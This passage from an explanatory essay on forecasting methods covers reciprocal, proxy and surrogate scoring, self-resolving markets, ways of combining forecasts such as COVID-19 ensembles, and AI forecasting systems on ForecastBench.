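The result changes if she thinks the others are biased. Suppose she puts a risk at 20%, expects the others to average 10%, and has an *α* of 1 and a *π* of 4. Her best forecast is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. A larger prize would move her forecast closer to 10%, which she believes is too low.

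Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language does best to ignore it if she expects the other team to miss it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But one person's discovery will barely move the team's median forecast unless she persuades many of her teammates.

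Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams would make this harder. An organiser can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and giving prizes for the best reasoning.

### A test against real outcomes

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that would resolve that month. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention or comprehension checks, or gave impossible answers. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

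The researchers divided these people at random into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed to be closest to the outcomes, as measured by what they were told was a Brier score. Another competed to be closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative number is better.

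| Group | Central forecast | All five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central forecasts, the two scored groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group. But the study was not precise enough to show that the two incentives work equally well, because the margin of error on the gap between the scored groups is roughly 0.14, while the whole benefit of scoring against outcomes was only 0.19.

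The group scored against outcomes did significantly better on a measure that used all five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. But this measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, which isn't a proper way to score a range, because a forecaster would get the best expected result by giving the same central number five times. The group scored against outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, so it had an advantage on this measure whether or not its confidence was justified.

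People paid to match the superforecasters did not come especially close to them. For the day's high in Central Park, the superforecasters' median was 82°F, compared with 76°F for the group paid to match them and 77°F for the group paid to match the actual outcome. On seven of the ten questions, the outcome group's median was at least as close to the superforecasters' median. Most participants probably tried to forecast the outcome, as their instructions advised. The experiment therefore supports the claim that paying people to match superforecasters makes them work harder, but it barely tests what people do when they know the superforecasters' opinions and think those opinions are wrong.

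### Thirteen policies and a wrong death toll

Karger and colleagues also used reciprocal scoring on questions that could never resolve, about how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead on such questions. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. The researchers therefore asked forecasters to predict deaths if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, and compared this prediction with a forecast of deaths without the policy change.

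In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks forecasting how many lives 11 policies and two packages of policies would save. Although the teams did not communicate, their rankings of the policies by central estimates of lives saved had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was lower for the 25th percentile (0.60) and the 75th (0.74). The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, about 48,000 in 2020.

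They also forecast total US deaths, which did resolve.

| Year | Median forecast | 95th percentile | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 450,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | 300,000 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The median forecasts gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in 2021, but the toll passed that figure with three months of the year left. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who predicted the higher toll, because the penalty depends on the distance from the other team's forecast.

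The correlation of 0.83 shows that a second skilled team would probably produce a similar ranking, but the correlation would be just as high if both teams had made the same mistake. The policy ranking could be right even though the death tolls were wrong, but the estimated benefits would probably be too small. A policy that prevents a fixed share of deaths would save about 35% more lives with a toll of 379,000 than with one of 280,000.

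Later studies supported parts of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite research that also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked highest of the single policies. The forecasters considered an order stricter than most American states' orders, which may explain some of the difference.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that agreement with published research would prove much. When he looked into the question himself, he judged one paper clearly the best and relied on it. Forecasters on both teams could have done the same, and they would then have agreed with each other and with the paper even if it was wrong.

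In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an estimated average of 15%. Seven people said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". So some of the most skilled forecasters had noticed that they could do well by keeping their forecasts close to their teammates'.

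### Correcting the stand-in

Reciprocal scoring uses another team's median as a stand-in for the outcome. Other researchers have tried to improve on this by correcting the stand-in before using it.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced proxy scoring rules in 2017. These put an estimate made from many people's forecasts into an ordinary scoring rule in place of the outcome. One such estimate is an extremised mean, which is the average forecast moved further from 50%:

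*x* = *m*ᵃ / (*m*ᵃ + (1 − *m*)ᵃ)

proxy score = (*q* − *x*)²

Here *m* is the average forecast, *q* is the forecast being scored, and *a* is a number above 1 that sets how far to move the average. Moving the average is meant to correct its tendency to be too cautious, which arises because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the value she expects *x* to have on average, so she has a reason to be honest only if that value equals her own belief.

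Surrogate scoring rules, which Yang Liu and colleagues described in 2020, start from a yes-or-no stand-in for the outcome and correct for how often it is wrong. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the stand-in is "no" when the true answer is yes, and *e*₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the true answer is no. If *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the Brier scores a forecast would get for a true yes and a true no, its surrogate score is

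if the stand-in is yes: [(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

if the stand-in is no: [(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Suppose a forecaster says 80%, the average forecast is 70%, *a* is 2, *e*₁ is 20% and *e*₀ is 10%. The extremised mean is then 84.5%.

| Way of scoring a forecast of 80% | Score |
|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.04 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.64 |
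| Proxy score | 0.002 |
| Surrogate score, stand-in is yes | −0.13 |
| Surrogate score, stand-in is no | 0.73 |

Individual surrogate scores look odd, but their average is correct. If the event happens, the stand-in is yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, so the expected surrogate score is exactly 0.04. An organiser who knows the error rates can therefore score people fairly, on average, without seeing the outcome.

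The stand-in's error rates are hard to know. With many similar questions, an organiser can estimate them from how often forecasters agree, provided that the forecasters err independently. If most of them make the same mistake, their agreement will make the stand-in look reliable. Suppose the organiser believes that *e*₁, the error rate when the event happens, is 20% when it is really 70%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 80% now has an expected score of 0.47, while a rival who said 20% has one of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the correction rewards the worse forecaster.

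### Markets that settle themselves

Ordinary prediction markets pay traders according to the outcome, but the market proposed in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) pays them according to the last forecast made. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market closes after 20 forecasts on average.

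The organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether she moved the forecast towards the final one:

payment = *r* × ln(*q* / *q*′) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*′))

Here *q* is her forecast, *q*′ is the one before it, and *r* is the final one. If she raises the forecast from 40% to 60% and the market closes at 80%, she earns 0.24 units. If it closes at 30%, she loses 0.16. When everyone repeats the previous number, nobody earns anything from the formula, so it doesn't reward the lazy agreement that would win Anna, Bob and Charlie their prize.

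The final forecaster is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecasts. Someone just before her could try to mislead her, so the last few forecasters get a flat fee. Earlier forecasters have less influence over her because many independent forecasts come in between.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market under several assumptions. Everyone must be fully rational and indifferent to risk, and know that the others are too. They must have a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Each person's private information must also be independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need very similar assumptions. But a self-resolving market can pay traders who share a mistaken prior for agreeing with each other, whereas in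 an ordinary market they lose money once the outcome is known.

The assumption that forecasters share a common prior is especially doubtful for forecasts about AI. If rational people share a prior and know each other's probabilities, they cannot keep disagreeing. Yet participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament exchanged arguments about AI for four months, and hardly any changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

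### Predicting what others think about AI risk

Participants in the same tournament predicted one another's forecasts, so it is the closest thing to a test of these methods on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

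People often overestimate how much others think like them, and this explains the result more simply than supposing that the less worried people judged the risk better. Suppose the group's median is 3%, and each participant guesses a number halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1% guesses 2% and is off by one point. Someone who puts it at 25% guesses 14% and is off by 11. An estimate can be at most three points below the median but can be far above it, so worried people would do worse at predicting the group even if they were right about the risk.

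*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Scoring people against a panel would bring back some risk of embarrassment, but for differing from the panel rather than for being wrong.

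If the people who best predicted others had also been the most accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, their lower estimates of risk would deserve more weight. Checking this requires comparing the two kinds of score directly, because a link between predicting others well and giving low estimates of risk doesn't show who was more accurate.

### When the panel shares an error

The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table uses this as the panel's figure and compares two imaginary forecasters to show what reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters would have rewarded.

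| Forecast | Squared distance from the panel | Brier score once AI won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00001 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.36 |

In 2022 the organiser would have paid the first forecaster and perhaps dropped the second, whose forecast was better. A larger panel would not have helped, because adding people who make the same error does not reduce it.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) explains why paying for agreement can discourage expertise. Most people asked which US state is closest to Africa will say Florida, though the answer is Maine. An expert who is paid to match other people's answers can therefore expect to earn more by saying Florida too.

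They also give an example in which students grade an essay. Two graders can judge its quality, writing or length, and each gets a signal of either "good" or "bad".

| What both graders judge | Chance each reads it correctly | Chance they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70% | 58% |
| Writing | 90% | 82% |
| Length | 100% | 100% |

In this example, length has nothing to do with quality, but graders who are paid for agreeing with each other earn the most by grading on length. Similarly, someone forecasting AI could skip the research and report the median of a well-known survey, expecting others to do the same.

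The wording of a question can have the same effect. According to a reader of the tournament report, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that he expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. If the wording shifts a whole panel's answers, a forecaster scored against that panel has an incentive to predict the shift and copy it.

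Kong and Schoenebeck's solution assumes that better-informed people know what less-informed people believe. The geography expert knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida, while someone who believes it is Florida is unlikely to predict the expert's answer. The method asks people for their own answer and for predictions of what less-informed people would say, and pays more for information that is harder to get. The organiser must either know which kinds of information are better or have enough similar questions to work this out. Neither is easy for AI risk, where experts and superforecasters can each argue that the other group is missing something.

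Karger and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that teams may agree because of "shared misconceptions". They propose pairing questions about outcomes with questions about what another team will forecast, and trusting scores on the second kind only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. For AI, an organiser could do this with questions that resolve within a year. If people who predict the panel's forecasts well also predict the outcomes well, that is some reason to score answers about 2050 against the panel's. An organiser can also check a forecaster's answers for consistency without waiting for outcomes, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

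### Interim scores for forecasts about 2050

A prize paid after a long wait provides little incentive. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026, and a forecaster may doubt that the organiser will still exist to pay it. Organisers can avoid the wait by scoring people against later forecasts of the same event. For example, they could compare forecasts made in 2026 with those of a panel in 2031, which will have seen five more years of evidence.

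Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of prediction markets on whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. A market in 2095 would forecast the outcome, one in 2090 would forecast the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. An analyst who knows that the chance is 52% when the market price implies 50% has little reason to tie up her money for decades. She might double her money if she could bet on whether the price in five years will be between 50% and 55%.

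When forecasts are scored against a panel's average, the choice of date can change which forecaster scores better. The LEAP superforecasters' average rating of AI's impact rose from 7.50 in 2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026. A forecaster who said 8 in 2025 was 0.50 from that year's average but only 0.11 from the later one, while a forecaster who said 7.5 matched the first average and missed the second by 0.39. Scoring against the later average would have favoured the forecaster who said 8, whether the superforecasters had learned something or followed a change in fashion.

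*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a much larger system for forecasts up to 2050, open to people and AI systems. Language models would turn vague predictions into claims with dates and measures. The system would then score each claim periodically, using proxy questions and the consensus of later forecasters. This is modeled on a futures exchange, which credits or charges traders every day as prices move. Forecasters could also sell their positions, so nobody would have to wait until 2050 to be paid. A forecaster whose prediction influenced another that later came true would receive part of the reward.

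Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that long-range forecasts lack an anchor that futures have. When a futures contract expires, its price must match the actual price of the goods, which gives traders a reason to correct errors. Nothing similar constrains the price of a forecast about 2050 in the meantime, so noise and sentiment could dominate it. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters against one another as an "artificial anchor", but those forecasters may share the opinions that set the price. The plan would label interim scores provisional and keep them separate from verified facts, so readers could at least see which rewards depended only on opinion.

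The problem may be worse with AI forecasters, because systems built on similar models and data tend to make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues propose larger rewards for forecasters whose answers are less correlated with the rest. This would conflict with their artificial anchor, which rewards forecasters for how their predictions relate to those of others. It could also reward eccentric guesses, because until some outcomes arrive, nobody can tell whether an unusual forecaster has avoided a shared error or made a new one.

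## Combining forecasts before anyone can be ranked

An organiser who can't tell which forecaster to trust can combine all the forecasts into one. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*), and Galton could find it without knowing which guessers were good.

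### Why averaging reduces error

Some forecasts are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. With squared errors, such as those in the Brier score, the gain is exact:

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean

Suppose three forecasters give an event 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.34. Their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Whatever the outcome, the mean forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasters do on average, although the best forecaster may beat it, as the third does here.

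The size of the gain depends on how similar the members' errors are. Suppose that *n* forecasts each have an error with variance *σ*², that any two errors have the correlation *ρ*, and that the forecasts are not too high or too low on average. Then

variance of the mean's error = *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With 20 forecasters and independent errors (*ρ* = 0), the variance is *σ*²/20 = 0.05*σ*², and the typical error falls by 78%. If *ρ* is 0.6, the variance is *σ*²(0.6 + 0.4/20) = 0.62*σ*², and the typical error falls by only 21%. These 20 forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

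Recruiting different kinds of forecasters can therefore be better than recruiting more of them. The mean of five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.36*σ*², compared with 0.61*σ*² for fifty forecasts with a correlation of 0.6. Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers and benchmark results. If their forecasts are all ten points too low, the average will also be ten points too low.

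### Four ways to combine the same forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%. The table shows four ways to combine them. The weighted mean gives half the weight to the person at 80%, assuming she has the best record, and divides the rest equally among the other four.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
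| Mean | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Weighted mean | 46% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Extremised | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

The 80% forecast raises the mean, but the median would be the same if that person had said 21%. The median is therefore less affected by blunders, but also by a lone forecaster who is right. Wang and colleagues find little consensus in the research on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

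Simple averages of forecasts often beat elaborate schemes that give better forecasters more weight. The likely reasons, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), are that organisers estimate the weights from too little data and that the process being forecast changes. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12. The best possible weights are 59% and 41%, which give an error variance of 59. Equal weights give 61, only 2 more. But an organiser who is misled by the first forecaster's lucky streak and uses weights of 80% and 20% gets 70, which is 9 more than with equal weights.

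An organiser can also extremise the combined forecast, moving it further from 50% as in proxy scoring. A common method averages the forecasters' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies the result by a factor such as 2, and converts it back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip land heads should give the next flip a 67% chance of heads. If two experts each see a different flip land heads, their forecasts average 67%, but their combined evidence supports 75%. If ten experts each see a different flip land heads, the average is still 67%, but the combined evidence supports 92%.

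But if all ten experts saw the same flip, 67% is already correct. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the organiser has to know where the experts got their information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), an organiser should extremise less when experts share more information, and should more often make the average less extreme instead.

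### Trained and untrained ensembles in the pandemic

The Forecast Hub had enough outcomes to test whether weights helped. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared untrained ensembles, which weight every model equally, with trained ones, which use the models' past scores to select or weight them. Their main trained method took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

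exp(−*θ* × relative WIS)

If *θ* is 0, all ten models get equal weight. If *θ* is 4, a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 gets about 3.3 times the weight of one with a relative WIS of 1.0. Each week, the researchers chose the *θ* that would have worked best over the recent past.

The ensemble methods were developed on US forecasts up to April 2021, then tested without further changes on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. They were also tested on forecasts for 32 European countries. The table compares the trained ensembles with an equally weighted median.

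| Forecasts | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, during development | Trained better | Trained better |
| US, new forecasts | Trained better | Trained worse |
| Europe, new forecasts | Trained worse | Trained worse |

Weighting models by their past performance improved the combined forecasts of US deaths because a few models, such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, kept forecasting well. The Hub adopted a weighted median for deaths in November 2021.

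Past scores were a poor guide to how well a model would forecast cases. After the team behind the best case model stopped submitting in June 2021, the trained ensemble shifted its weight to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The ensemble had given it more weight just as its forecasts were getting worse, and much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

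Capping any one model's weight at 20% or 30% would have greatly reduced the combined forecast's errors for cases, mostly near the peaks. The Hub introduced a 30% cap in January 2022, although Ray and colleagues caution that they found this limit by looking back at past forecasts. In Europe, about half the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the best ten overall left some countries with very few forecasts.

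Researchers who combined COVID-19 forecasts found most consistently that medians were safer than means. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, and a week later officials reassigned those deaths to earlier weeks. In the meantime, some teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. The equally weighted mean usually scored about as well as the median, but extreme forecasts like these occasionally ruined it. Removing outliers before averaging would be risky, because sometimes only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth.

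### Weights for slow questions

The Hub could update its weights every Monday using recent outcomes from more than fifty places, but a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. An organiser can take weights from questions that resolve sooner, but must assume that the same people will be good at both. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave no clear guidance on this, and Karlen-pypm's fall from best to worst shows that a track record can mislead even on the same kind of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes applying track-record weights to long-range questions as an open problem.

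Forecasters can be scored against one another without using outcomes. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) did this with several methods, including proxy and surrogate scores. They then combined only the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. Across 14 sets of past questions, this was more consistently accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts.

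Like reciprocal scoring, this method can fail when forecasters share an error. In all 14 sets, the majority was right on more than half of the yes-or-no questions. But in the tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave a less than 50% chance to each of the four AI outcomes that occurred.

Researchers can also select forecasts by the quality of their written explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports a test that took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest on various measures. Some selections did better than all thirty combined, but fewer did when the researchers used the median instead of the mean. Taking the median of all the forecasts already provides some of the benefit of removing weak ones.

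### What combining achieved on AI questions

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between groups.

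The medians did less well against simple rules. The evidence that they beat a forecast of no change was weak, and there was no evidence that they beat extending the current trend. These results cover all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate technology, so they don't show how the medians did on AI alone. Still, an organiser who pays a panel to forecast AI should publish a trend line beside the panel's median, since one costs almost nothing to produce.

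Combining could not fix the forecasts of whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%, so once AI won gold, no weighted average of the two could have had a Brier score better than 0.84. Extremising would have made the score worse, because doubling the log-odds turns the experts' 8.6% into 0.9%.

Metaculus reports better results on its own AI questions, where both its community forecast and a version that uses past performance and extremising clearly beat naive baselines. It argues that an earlier claim of near-chance performance on yes-or-no questions depended on a small subset of them.

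### Medians that hide two camps

Suppose five members of a ten-person panel expect artificial general intelligence in 2032 and the other five expect it in 2068. The median forecast is 2050, a date none of them expects. If one person switches from 2068 to 2032, the median moves to 2032, although the other nine have not changed their forecasts.

Asking for probabilities does not solve this, because an organiser can combine them in two ways. She can average the probabilities that people give to each date (a linear opinion pool), or the dates to which people give the same probability, such as everyone's 10% date (quantile averaging). Suppose the early camp's forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the late camp's follow one centred on 2068 with a standard deviation of 10 years.

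| Forecast | By 2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early camp | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Late camp | 0.3% | 21% | 79% |
| Average of quantiles | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Average of probabilities | 50% | 11% | 39% |

Both combined forecasts have a mean of 2050. But a government using the quantile average would see only a 6% chance of AGI by 2040, even though half the panel is almost certain of it. Taking the median of each quantile, as the Forecast Hub did, gives the same result when the camps are equal in size.

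In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (2023), Howerton, Runge and colleagues suggest how to choose between these methods when no outcomes are available. They recommend quantile averaging when forecasts differ because of random noise around a shared view, and a linear pool when forecasts represent different possible futures. They tested this with simulated epidemics in which half the models assumed that immunity fades and half assumed that it lasts. For total cases, the pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes, because the quantile average put much of its probability on totals between the two groups' predictions. The quantile average did slightly better for the size of the first peak, which fading immunity did not affect.

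Disagreement about whether AI will rapidly improve itself is much more like the dispute over immunity than like random noise. In the LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the total variance in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts' forecasts all had the same basic shape, quantile averaging would discard the variance from disagreement and make the combined spread about 30% too narrow.

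LEAP's median expert date for AGI was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, with all three figures assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. These figures are more useful than the median alone, but they don't show whether most experts are individually unsure or are split into groups that are confident in different dates. The median also doesn't show the disagreement about the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median expert expected a score of 33% by 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

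Organisers should therefore publish the full distribution of individual forecasts, with names removed if necessary. They should also ask forecasters why they disagree, since a set of dates may not reveal the reasons. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not on how soon it would arrive, so a panel could agree on every date and still disagree about the economic effects.

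### Who answers for an ensemble

An ensemble can leave no one accountable for a bad forecast. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) note in *Beyond forecast leaderboards* that joint forecasting projects often publish or use only the ensemble. If it fails, each member can blame the others. Members also have less reason to work hard, because one member's error of 20 percentage points moves a mean of 20 forecasts by only one point and may not move a median at all. When Ray and colleagues illustrated the extreme forecasts for Ohio, they withheld the teams' names to avoid drawing "undue attention" to them, since many other teams had made similar errors.

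An organiser who combines forecasts can still score each forecaster separately. The Forecast Hub kept every team's forecast files, so Cramer and colleagues could rank the models. A panel that promises anonymity can keep each member's record under a code number. The record can then affect her pay and her weight in the ensemble, but not her public reputation.

However, a model's individual score does not fully measure what it adds to an ensemble. Suppose four models forecast 80, 85, 90 and 160 deaths, and 100 people die. The ensemble's mean forecast is 103.75, with a squared error of about 14. Without the model that forecast 160, the squared error would be 225. Without the one that forecast 90, it would be about 69. The least accurate model improved the ensemble most because it was the only one that was too high.

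Kim and colleagues found a real case in forecasts of deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021. The model CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had a WIS of 123.4, against 20.4 for Karlen-pypm, yet it contributed most to an ensemble that took the mean of nine models. They propose measuring each model's contribution by how much the ensemble's score worsens without it. A fuller version averages this effect over every possible smaller ensemble.

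Among ten models scored over 109 weeks, the more accurate ones generally contributed more to the accuracy of the mean forecast, so the Massachusetts case was an exception. Five of the models each made the mean of all ten less accurate. A long record matters because a model that always predicts too many deaths will look valuable whenever the others predict too few. Measuring either accuracy or contribution requires outcomes, so neither can yet be used to judge a forecast about 2040.

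The organisers can be held accountable sooner, because they choose the members and the method and decide whether to publish the result. The Forecast Hub's directors accepted that responsibility when they withdrew their case forecasts. The organisers of an AI panel should announce how they will combine the forecasts before seeing them. Otherwise, with the five forecasts in the earlier example, they could publish anything from 5% to 46% and call it the panel's view.

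## Judging AI systems that forecast

Human panels like those in the previous sections are slow and expensive to consult. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks to work on a problem. A language model with a search engine can answer in minutes, and several companies now build specialised forecasting systems, or bots, around such models. Alexander writes that these systems equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Most of the evidence comes from two live contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval.

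### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket. Epoch AI notes that no model can have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when forecasts are due. Developers may give their systems search tools or combine several models. A new entry joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough questions have resolved for a fairly stable ranking.

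*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024. Their median forecast is the standard that AI systems try to beat. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved.

Current systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. For market questions, the organisers correct for this by subtracting the error of the market price on the day that forecasts were due:

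adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on questions where the market price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Lower is better, and zero means no improvement on the market. The leaderboard converts this to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

*C* is the market price's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.077 on 11 August 2026. The table gives Dominus's figures for that date.

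| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Best system from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did about as well on these questions as always answering 50%, which would score about 50. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

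Index values from different dates aren't comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and could not change. It fell because *C* rose when the markets did worse on newer questions.

### The dispute over parity

In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat every language model on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put their lead at 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. Based on the trend, it projected that the models would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable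 from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

The LEAP panel had expected slower progress. Its median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, and its median expert thought this would happen by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, so the panel may still be right, but the trend line better predicted how close AI would be to them by mid-2026.

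"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equal". On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is better than the superforecasters' by 0.005. The 95% range for the superforecasters' score alone, −0.035 to −0.002, is about seven times as wide as that gap, so 57 questions are too few to tell which forecasts better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not changed since July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment connecting the two becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. ForecastBench therefore doesn't show that AI can match a team of superforecasters working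 as usual.

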